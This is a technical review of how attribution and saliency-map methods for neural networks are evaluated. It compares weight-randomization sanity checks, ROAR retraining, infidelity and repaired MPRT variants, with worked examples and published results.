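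The deletion test has a similar weakness if it measures accuracy. Without $x_1$, the small weights determine the predictions, and $f_A$ still classifies every example correctly while $f_B$ falls to 50% accuracy. Measuring the score for the correct label, $y f(x)$, avoids the problem. Deleting $x_1$ lowers that score by 2 in both networks, and deleting $x_2$ lowers it by at most 0.1.

### Why a correct map must change but a changed map need not be correct

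Write $U(f, x)$ for the set of features that network $f$ uses on input $x$, and $H(f, x)$ for the set that a method highlights. The method is correct for $f$ on this input if $H(f, x) = U(f, x)$. Now take a second network $g$ that uses different features on the same input. If the method is correct for both networks, then

$$H(f, x) = U(f, x) \neq U(g, x) = H(g, x)$$

so the two maps must differ. If they highlight the same features, at least one of them is wrong.

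For example, let $f = 2x_1$ and $g = 2x_2$. The fixed map ranks $x_1$ first for both functions, which is right for $f$ and wrong for $g$. A map that changes with the function can also be wrong. The shifted map changes from $(0, 2, 0)$ for $f$ to $(0, 0, 2)$ for $g$, so it highlights $x_2$ when the function uses only $x_1$, and $x_3$ when the function uses only $x_2$.

The argument holds only if the two networks use different features, and randomizing the weights doesn't guarantee this. If the three new weights are independent draws from one distribution, the largest is on $x_1$ a third of the time, and a correct map should then still rank $x_1$ first. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspect that requiring a map to change is too weak a condition to distinguish existing methods.

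*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an assumption that seems to conflict with this example. Under the assumption, two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The networks $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ give the same output on every example in the dataset, yet their correct maps differ. The conflict disappears if "the same predictions" includes predictions on inputs outside the dataset, because the networks' outputs differ when $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ does not.

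### A wrong map that passes everything

The randomization and deletion tests together single out the gradient map in the table, but they can't do so in general. Suppose a method gives $x_1$ its correct score $w_1$, gives $x_2$ half of that, and gives $x_3$ nothing. For $f = 2x_1$ the map is $(2, 1, 0)$. This map changes with the weights, ranks the right feature first, and gets the best ROAR score, 50%, even though it credits $x_2$, which the network doesn't use.

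A test of the scores themselves exposes the error. Shanklin and colleagues discuss one called infidelity, proposed by Yeh and colleagues, which compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that occurs. For a map $\phi$ and a random change $I$ subtracted from the input, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

and lower is better. Take the input $(1, 1, 1)$ and set one feature, chosen at random, to zero. The gradient map predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The map $(2, 1, 0)$ predicts a fall of 1 when $x_2$ goes, but nothing happens, so its infidelity is $(0 + 1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.33$. The shifted map is wrong by 2 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives $(4 + 4 + 0)/3 \approx 2.67$.

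The gradient map gets a perfect score because $f$ is linear, unlike a deep network. Infidelity also can't show that the fixed map ignores the network, which requires a comparison between networks, because the fixed map and the half-right method get identical scores on this one.

### Real methods in the same grid

Published tests of real methods also give different combinations of results. Most date from 2018 to 2021, and they used different networks and datasets, so the grid below is only a rough guide.

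Some of the ROAR results come from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which tested several methods on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, retrained accuracy did not fall until the researchers had removed 70% of the pixels. Grad-CAM did well, as did the paper's own method, InputIBA, which searches for a mask that lets through only the pixels the network needs for its prediction. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than InputIBA, but smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. InputIBA maps also changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights.

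Song and colleagues tested a counterpart to the fixed map on real photographs. They deleted one random rectangle from each picture in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, without using a network to choose its position. When the rectangle covered 90% of the picture, a retrained network reached 5.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% when they deleted the same share of pixels scattered at random. They also proved, in a two-feature case, that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all information about the network.

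In the grid, "unsigned" means that the researcher dropped the minus signs before ranking the pixels. The unsigned maps beat random deletion only slightly.

| | Poor ROAR score | Good ROAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes when weights are randomized | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all signed | Grad-CAM, InputIBA, unsigned gradient |
| Map changes little or not at all | Signed Guided Backpropagation, Sobel edge filter | Unsigned Integrated Gradients, unsigned Guided Backpropagation, random rectangle |

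With signed scores, Integrated Gradients passes the randomization check but does poorly on ROAR. Dropping the signs reverses both results, because randomization destroys the signs and the signs also worsen the ROAR score. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients, without qualification, as passing the randomization checks, which is true only of the signed scores.

A map in the top right cell depends on the weights and marks pixels that hold much of the information about the label. This makes it a reasonable candidate for further tests but does not show that the network used those pixels, because the half-right method above is also in this cell.

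The top left cell permits the weakest conclusion, because it contains both the correct gradient map of $f_B$ and the shifted map of $f_A$. If a method passes randomization, a poor ROAR score is therefore a reason to intervene on the original network rather than to discard the method.

A map in the bottom right cell is at best a guide to the data. Deleting what it marks removes information about the label, but the map would have marked much the same places whatever the network had learned. Neither test supports a map in the bottom left cell, though it could still be right about one network by luck, as the fixed map is about $x_1$. The conclusion is narrower for Guided Backpropagation, because its maps do respond to the early layers.

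The grid omits SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the best methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, because Sarpong and Commey's table of randomization results doesn't include them. On Birdsnap, both did best when applied to Guided Backpropagation, where removing 90% of the pixels cut accuracy after retraining to 5.2%. If Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change when the top layers are randomized, averages of their squares should hardly change either, which would put that version of SmoothGrad-Squared in the bottom right cell. In the three-feature example, VarGrad applied to gradients gives $(0, 0, 0)$, because the slopes of a linear function are constant.

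The tests disagree in the same way on newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from SplitLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps.

The row can also depend on how the researcher compares maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that the maps built into its medical image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals after full randomization, although the patch rankings became negatively correlated and the top tenth of patches overlapped barely more than expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores can easily have high cosine similarity despite different rankings. For example, the maps $(10, 11, 12)$ and $(12, 11, 10)$ rank the features in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is $361/365 \approx 0.99$. RISE maps also had a cosine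 similarity close to 1 in the study, so the paper treats their strong deletion and insertion results with caution.

### Two separate items on a checklist

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of networks that plan delivery routes, shows what a researcher can miss by reporting only one kind of test. In its deletion test, altering the stop with the highest gradient score changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. For one of the network designs, this happened only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones. The study concludes that part of that network's map comes from the architecture. The deletion results alone look like good evidence for the maps and would not have revealed this. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps also got nearly equal deletion scores, even though they differed on which kinds of features mattered.

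In 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist that lists the two kinds of evidence separately. Item R8 is the result of at least one randomization check, on the weights or on the labels. Item R9 is at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, meaning how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Another item is whether the scores are signed, which matters for Integrated Gradients. In one of their sample reports, for a credit-risk model, R8 is a cosine similarity below 0.1 between the maps with trained and random weights, and R9 includes an infidelity of 0.012. Sarpong and Commey do not present the checklist as an agreed standard.

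*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, reports its evidence this way. It calls the randomization result "sensitivity" and the deletion result "faithfulness", and notes that other papers use "faithfulness" for both. It runs both checks on forecasts of Hurricane Laura, on 50 random targets, and on the 50 targets with the largest errors.

Item R9 has a gap because it accepts infidelity, deletion curves or ROAR as the measure of faithfulness. A researcher using the half-right method could satisfy both R8 and R9 with a map that credits $x_2$, by reporting a pass for R8 and the best possible ROAR score for R9. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness tests because it changes the model, while the tests they cover keep the model fixed. The checklist would be stricter if R9 required a measure taken on the original network and listed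 ROAR separately as evidence about the data.

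## Whether a map that survives randomization ignores the weights

Adebayo and colleagues advised against debugging with Guided Backpropagation because its maps hardly change when a network's top layers are randomized. Several researchers dispute that inference, because two maps can look alike even if the method depends on the weights. The similarity measure may hide the change, the trained and randomized networks may respond to the same part of the image, or the random layers may leave much of the network's computation intact.

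### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three people who had proposed Integrated Gradients, wrote an early reply titled *A Note about*. They re-examined a result from *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, the workshop paper that preceded the main study by Adebayo and colleagues. The workshop paper had found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the Integrated Gradients maps of a small MNIST network and those of its randomized copies.

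Sundararajan and Taly traced this to the analysis, which had dropped the minus signs and included the black background. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. Without minus signs, zero is the lowest possible score, so these pixels share the lowest rank in both maps, whatever the weights are.

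A short calculation shows how much the ties matter. Suppose a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. The rank correlation is then approximately

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

For $z = 0.5$ this gives 0.86, which fits a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly in which two random lists with half their entries at zero had a correlation above 0.8. For $z = 0.8$ it gives 0.98, so two maps that share only a black background look almost identical by this measure.

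When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized. It settled at about 0.4 instead of zero because both maps were still multiplied by the brightness of the same picture. Multiplying pictures by unrelated random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424, so 0.4 is about as low as the measure can go here. When they restored the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

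They also drew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In the trained network's maps, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign. In the random networks' maps, the strokes broke up into pieces of opposite sign.

Adebayo and colleagues said that they addressed these concerns in their main paper, where the signed correlations for Integrated Gradients also fall to zero. This largely settles the numerical question, but it is less clear whether people notice the change of signs. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the picture, not the numbers, and that nobody had carefully studied how viewers interpret the difference. They also say they haven't shown that attribution methods are trustworthy, only that the workshop paper hadn't shown them to be untrustworthy.

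### With and without the multiplier

The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ in Integrated Gradients depends only on the picture and the baseline, so randomizing the weights can't change it. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured its influence by leaving it out. They randomized an Inception network step by step from the top down. From the third step on, the maps without the factor looked random, while the ordinary maps still showed the picture. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was about half as high without the factor. Removing the multiplier from DeepLIFT also made its maps sensitive to the weights.

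They then ran the same test on text, using BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After randomization, the maps had a median cosine similarity of about zero to the originals, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the pattern that the factor would otherwise impose.

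Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results about images don't carry over to text, but part of the contrast may come from their use of SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation on the images, it fell to about zero after the first step, with and without the factor, much as it did for text.

They recommend looking at a map both with and without the multiplier. This is sensible, though removing the multiplier has a drawback, because the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

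Kokhlikyan and colleagues' results also cast doubt on some of the map changes that count in a method's favour. For ordinary Integrated Gradients on Inception, the average infidelity (lower is better) over ten pictures was 2.8 with the trained weights, about 1,200 after the second step of the cascade and 12.7 million after the third. Part of the rise may only reflect larger outputs, but they suspect that random weights also make the network's function rougher, so the computer approximates the integral less accurately. If so, a map can change partly because of numerical errors.

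### Whether the task decides the result

If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a correct map for a trained network will highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do the same. The two maps can therefore look alike even when the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, since many of its photographs show a single centred object.

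They express the objection as a causal graph. The task $T$ determines which pictures $X$ the researcher uses and, through training, which network $M$. The picture and the network together determine the map $S$. Besides the direct arrow from $M$ to $S$, there is a roundabout path from $M$ back to $T$ and through $X$ to $S$, which Yona and Greenfeld regard as confounding. Their remedy is to average the effect of training over several tasks:

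$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. The original test uses only the natural task.

"Confounding" may be the wrong word, because the original test compares two maps of the same picture, and holding $X$ fixed blocks the path through it. The formula still shows that training can change a method's maps greatly for one task and hardly at all for another, so failing the test on one task does not prove that the method ignores the weights in general.

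To show this, Yona and Greenfeld invented tasks for which a trained network should respond to different pixels than a random one:

- They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST pictures and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. For an intact digit, its Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's map.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object that determined its answer.
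- They joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random order. Only one of the two determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the espresso alone. The maps of a random ResNet-18, and of one without the fine-tuning, highlighted both halves.

Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the results to prefer gradients. They suggest comparing methods task by task instead of ruling one out altogether.

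Their evidence consists of sample maps without similarity scores. It also doesn't address the complaint that remained after Adebayo and colleagues corrected their paper, that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the late layers. A network that learns to ignore baboons can do so by changing its early filters, its late layers or both. Comparing its map with one from a completely random network shows that the map depends on some of the weights, but doesn't show which ones.

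### Occlusion puts the methods in a different order

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backpropagation maps do well when researchers cover the highlighted regions and measure the effect on the output. One would expect them to do badly if they contained little information about the network. The team used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). In each photograph, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, one after another with the same squares from a blurred copy.

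The prediction fell much faster with Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation than with gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation scored worse than the gradient methods when Binder and colleagues randomized networks from the top down.

The blurred filling may have raised the winners' scores. Blurring removes outlines but barely changes a patch of clear sky, so a map that traces outlines could do well in this test without depending on the network. The comparison did not include an edge filter as a control.

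A newer comparison, in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar gap using a different replacement for the removed pixels. It replaced pixels with the picture's mean colour, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how far the class score fell over the first 20% of pixels. Larger numbers in the table mean a larger fall and so a better map.

| Ranking of the pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
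| Guided Backpropagation | 2.302 | 1.757 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.851 | 1.226 |
| Random | 1.585 | 1.067 |
| SplitLRP | 1.473 | 0.697 |

Guided Backpropagation had an advantage on VGG-16 because the study chose the layer for its maps by trying several on separate pictures. On ResNet-18, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both used the first convolutional layer, and the gap between them was about as large as on VGG-16.

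The last row suggests that not every map that survives randomization is a good one that the test misjudged. SplitLRP maps hardly change when the top three layers of VGG-16 are randomized, and they also did worse than a random order here. The method rewrites a ReLU network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights, then passes relevance down through them. Each step multiplies the relevances by non-negative shares, the condition under which Sixt and colleagues proved that maps converge to a single pattern.

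On VGG-16, SplitLRP's brightest pixel still lay inside the object in 87% of the pictures, compared with 46% for random scores. A person looking at the maps would probably approve of them. SplitLRP's poor result on deletion is only weak evidence against it, because random deletion scatters damage over the whole picture, and other methods with compact maps, such as Grad-CAM++, also scored below random deletion.

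### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues looked for causes of the reversal and found one in the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$ taken from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance, $c$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. They prove that if the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance. Since a low SSIM after randomization counts as a good result, a method that returns pure noise gets one of the best possible scores.

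Noise also helps a method that isn't pure noise. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern copied from the picture, with variance $s$, and independent noise, with variance $n$. The covariance of the two maps is $s$. If the means are equal and the constants are negligible, SSIM is

$$\frac{2s}{2(s+n)} = \frac{s}{s+n}$$

The result is 1 without noise, so the method fails, but it drops to 0.1 with nine times as much noise as pattern, and the method seems to pass. Both maps contain the same copied pattern and are equally informative about the learned weights.

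The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so Binder and colleagues conclude that one can't separate the effect of randomizing the network from the amount of noise in the maps. Dividing the maps by a constant to put them on a common scale doesn't help, because the proof still holds.

This argument weakens the case for gradients more than it strengthens the case for Guided Backpropagation. Noise can make a method pass the randomization test when it shouldn't. But if a method's maps are clean and look alike before and after randomization, the similarity is real and still needs an explanation.

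### What the random layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues explain it by arguing that the networks are partly alike too. In the early steps of the cascade, only the top of the network is random. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g\big(\phi(x), \theta_R\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers, whose weights $\theta_R$ are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of upper layers can make the output respond to it. A correct map must give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomization, and these shared zeros make the two maps similar.

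They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the weights up to the twelfth layer and randomizing the rest five times. Relevance propagation still highlighted faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, and still left out grass, skin and the surface of a lake. The lake and the grass already had low relevance in a map of the twelfth layer's activity, which doesn't involve the random layers.

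Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet, they add a copy of a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's weights. Suppose the copied signal contributes 9 to the score for "fish" and the weighted path contributes 1. If randomizing the layer changes the weighted contribution to −0.5, the score falls only from 10 to 8.5, and a correct map should stay nearly the same. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The relevance that passed through the skip connection hardly changed, and the relevance that passed through the random weights changed a lot but was too weak to alter the whole map.

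They give a further reason that applies to any ReLU network. Consider one unit in a layer with new random weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution around zero. Some of its inputs are at least $K$ times as large as the others. If the total contribution of the large inputs is positive, the probability that the small inputs contribute more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}$$

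where $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of small and large inputs. With equal numbers and $K = 10$, the probability is about 3%. With 100 small inputs for every large one, it is 25%.

Regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output of the random upper layers too. Gradient times input, relevance propagation with the β-rule, and methods based on Shapley values give larger scores to larger contributions, so those regions stay bright in their maps. The proof covers only a single unit, but the VGG-16 maps are consistent with its prediction.

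Top-down randomization is therefore a poor way to rank attribution methods. If the network's output still depends on much the same regions after randomization, the method whose map changes most is not the most accurate.

But the defence covers only the steps at which some trained layers remain, and none remain at the end of the cascade. By then the large activations come from random filters, yet Adebayo and colleagues maintain in their correction that a Guided Backpropagation map of a fully random network still resembles the picture. Nie and colleagues also found that the method gives nearly the same map for different classes when every weight is trained, which the defence doesn't explain. If the lower layers ignore the lake, the lake will be dark in the map for every class, but that doesn't explain why the cat is bright in the map for the dog.

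Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour and therefore the explanation. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the maps at all, and object only to ranking the methods that pass. They concede that occlusion is imperfect because it creates unnatural pictures and its results vary depending on what fills the covered area. But they consider it more relevant than the randomization test because it examines a particular trained network, whereas nobody would use a network with random top layers.

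### Two repaired tests

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repaired versions of the parameter randomization test (MPRT). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) reports detailed results for both.

**Smooth MPRT** reduces the noise before comparing the maps. The researcher averages the maps of $N$ slightly noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, once with the trained network (maps $e_i$) and once with the randomized one (maps $\hat{e}_i$). The score is the similarity of the two averages:

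$$\rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{e}_i\Big)$$

The randomization runs from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers can't pass their patterns to random upper ones. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because using more changed the results little.

If noise explained most of the gradients' advantage, averaging should have nearly erased it. On ImageNet, the SSIM of gradient and SmoothGrad maps rose strongly, while that of maps from Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation with the $z^+$-rule barely changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging 50 copies may leave some noise, but the result suggests that noise accounts for a fairly small part of the gap.

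**Efficient MPRT** doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and measures how evenly they are spread with the entropy

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

The test measures the disorder $\xi$ of the trained network's map $e$ and of the map $\hat{e}$ from a fully randomized network. The score is the relative increase in disorder, $(\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e))/\xi(e)$. The reasoning is that a random network's output is more uncertain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. The test needs only two maps per picture, and pure noise no longer gets the best score, because it is equally disordered before and after randomization.

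The drawback is that entropy doesn't depend on where the attribution values are. Suppose a map of four pixels has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. If randomization changes them to 1, 0, 0, 0, the map highlights a different feature, but the entropy is the same and the score is 0. If randomization changes them to 0, 1, 2, 3, with each value in its own bin, the entropy rises from 0.56 to 1.39 and the score is about 1.5. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a map is independent of the weights, because a correct method could also score zero if the original and randomized networks each relied on a single, different pixel.

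Hedström and colleagues found that the new test changed the rankings considerably, with Guided Backpropagation moving ahead of gradients and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or relevance propagation with the ε-rule ranked below them by small margins.

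Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. A reliable test should give stable scores and rankings when the image or the weights change slightly, and different ones when they change a lot. The researchers scored this from 0 to 1. The score measures only consistency, so a test can score well and still be wrong. In all 16 comparisons, one of the repaired versions came first (Efficient MPRT in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven). The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the highest score for any version was 0.74. Many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

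All ten methods tested produced maps that changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all ten pass the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues would keep. That check still excludes the Sobel filter, but it doesn't help in choosing among the methods people use. The stricter version, based on how much a map changes, does separate them, but its results depend on the order in which the layers are randomized, the noise and the measure used.

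### How researchers use the test now

The original test remains in use despite the criticism. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods for explanations, lists it among measures of fidelity to the model. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles a network's weights from the top down and from the bottom up, and finds that the structure of its maps disappears after the first layer in both directions. Using both orders is a good precaution, since trained lower layers could preserve a pattern only when the shuffling starts from the top. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, uses Efficient MPRT together with the Random Logit test, which needs no random network and measures the SSIM between an image's map for the correct class and its map for another class.

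The routing study *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* alters the input instead of comparing maps. It measures how often altering the highest-scored stop changes the trained network's decision, then divides that rate by the same rate for a copy with random weights. It treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that the map reflects the architecture. Networks that process the stops as a graph did better by this measure than a standard attention network.

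The ratio avoids the problems of SSIM, but it can be near 1 even when both maps are right. This can happen if the researcher computes a new map for the random copy. A perfectly accurate method would find the decisive stop in that network too, and altering it could change the network's decision as often as in the trained network. A low ratio is therefore easier to interpret if one also knows how often altering a randomly chosen stop changes each network's decision.

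A similar question arises for the internal features of language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable-looking features even from transformers with random weights. So a recognisable feature isn't evidence that the model learned anything, since patterns in the text can pass through random layers, as the outline of a bird can in an image network. But the result doesn't show that the features don't depend on the weights. Trained and random transformers could yield different features that are equally easy to interpret, just as two maps can have equal entropy but different bright pixels.

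### What would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that a correct map should change when the features a network uses change, but they disagree about how much randomizing the top layers changes those features. A researcher could measure this at each step of the cascade by covering each patch of a picture in turn and recording the effect on the class score in the trained network and in the partly random one.

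Suppose covering two patches lowers the trained network's score by 5 and 1. A map that hardly changes after randomization is right if the effects become 4 and 1, as Binder and colleagues argue, but wrong if they become 1 and 5. They suggest excluding the parts of the network that randomization can't affect, such as skip connections, but note that this requires a different procedure for each architecture. Measuring the effects directly would work for every architecture. The researcher would have to repeat the measurement with several fillings for the covered patches and include an edge filter as a control, since blurring favours outlines.

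A more pointed version of this experiment could use Yona and Greenfeld's joined photographs. For their trained ResNet-18, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. One could keep the network's convolutional layers, randomize only the final layer, and measure how much the score changes when each half of the picture is covered. If covering the baboon still had almost no effect, the lower layers would have already discarded it, and a map that still showed only the espresso would be correct. If covering the baboon now changed the score as much as covering the espresso did, but the map still showed only the espresso, the map would not reflect weights that matter.

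## Whether accuracy after retraining describes the original network

ROAR evaluates one network's attribution maps using the accuracy of other networks, which Hooker and colleagues list as a limitation of the test. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise says that deletion without retraining measures a particular model, whereas ROAR is more of an indicator of whether an attribution method finds the dataset's key features.

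Researchers disagree about how much the retrained networks' accuracy reveals about the original network. Retrained networks can learn features that the original ignored, and they can also learn from traces that the deletion leaves in the images.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that some people want attributions to learn how a particular model behaves, while others want to learn how the features in the data relate to the outcome.

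They show the difference with Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. Calculating them requires a value for the model's output when only a set $S$ of features is known. There are two ways to define it:

$$v_{\text{model}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{data}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In the first formula, *do* means that the researcher sets the known features by hand and draws the unknown ones from the data regardless of the known values. This can create impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man. In the second formula, the researcher draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones.

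For the network $f = 2x_1$, with $x_2$ an exact copy of $x_1$, the first formula gives the input $(1, 1, 1)$ the scores $(2, 0, 0)$ and the second gives it $(1, 1, 0)$. The second formula gives the copy half the credit because knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The first formula gave body mass index a score of zero, while the second gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with the model's inputs. The second score misrepresents how the model calculates its prediction, but it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its makers left out.

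Someone refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of score and replaced up to ten of the features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the first kind of score, which in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the weight times the distance from the average. This was almost bound to happen, because that score is exactly the change the test makes.

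A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response needs an explanation that is true to the data. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model with an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The second kind of score found more of the 40 genes because it also gave weight to genes that the model did not use.

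Changing the penalty so that the model itself spread its weight over correlated genes had a similar benefit. The first kind of score then recovered more of the 40 than before. The two purposes therefore conflict less when a model uses all the copies of a piece of information.

Chen and colleagues don't discuss ROAR, but it suits the biologist better than the loan applicant. A ranking gets the best ROAR score when removing its top features eliminates every usable copy of the information about the label, whether or not the original network used each copy. The score also depends on the architecture, which limits what the new networks can learn from the data.

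### Recomputing the scores after each round

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) changes ROAR to deal with redundancy. Its example is a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a network relies on "great" and a correct map ranks that word first. After ROAR masks it, a new network can still recognise a positive review from "liked". If the map ranks "movie" second, the next round of masking still leaves "liked" in place.

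Their version, recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the intact texts and score every token (a word or part of a word).
2. In each text, replace the top 10% of tokens with a special mask token.
3. Train a new network on the masked texts, and use it to compute new scores.
4. Mask another 10% according to the new scores, and keep the earlier masks in place.
5. Continue in this way, and compare the performance at each stage with that of networks trained on randomly masked texts.

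In the example, the second network has to rely on "liked". Its map should therefore rank that word first, and the next round should remove it. Hooker and colleagues had recommended recomputing the scores for decision stumps but considered it unnecessary for deep networks.

Madsen and colleagues first tried Recursive ROAR, their version of ROAR, on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data with 16 inputs. They used a linear model's weights as the attribution map. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, and ordinary ROAR gave a worse one.

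They then tested four kinds of score on eight text datasets. To summarize a curve in one number, they compare it with the curve for random masking. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens by score, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same fraction at random. Their measure, RACU, is a ratio of areas:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

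A RACU of 100% would mean that the first masked tokens contained everything useful, and 0% means that the method did no better than random masking. For example, suppose random masking lowers accuracy in a straight line from 90% to 50%. If masking by attribution score lowers accuracy in a straight line to 50% by the halfway point, and accuracy then stays there, RACU is 50%.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and RoBERTa is a pre-trained transformer.

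| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Questions about three facts (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

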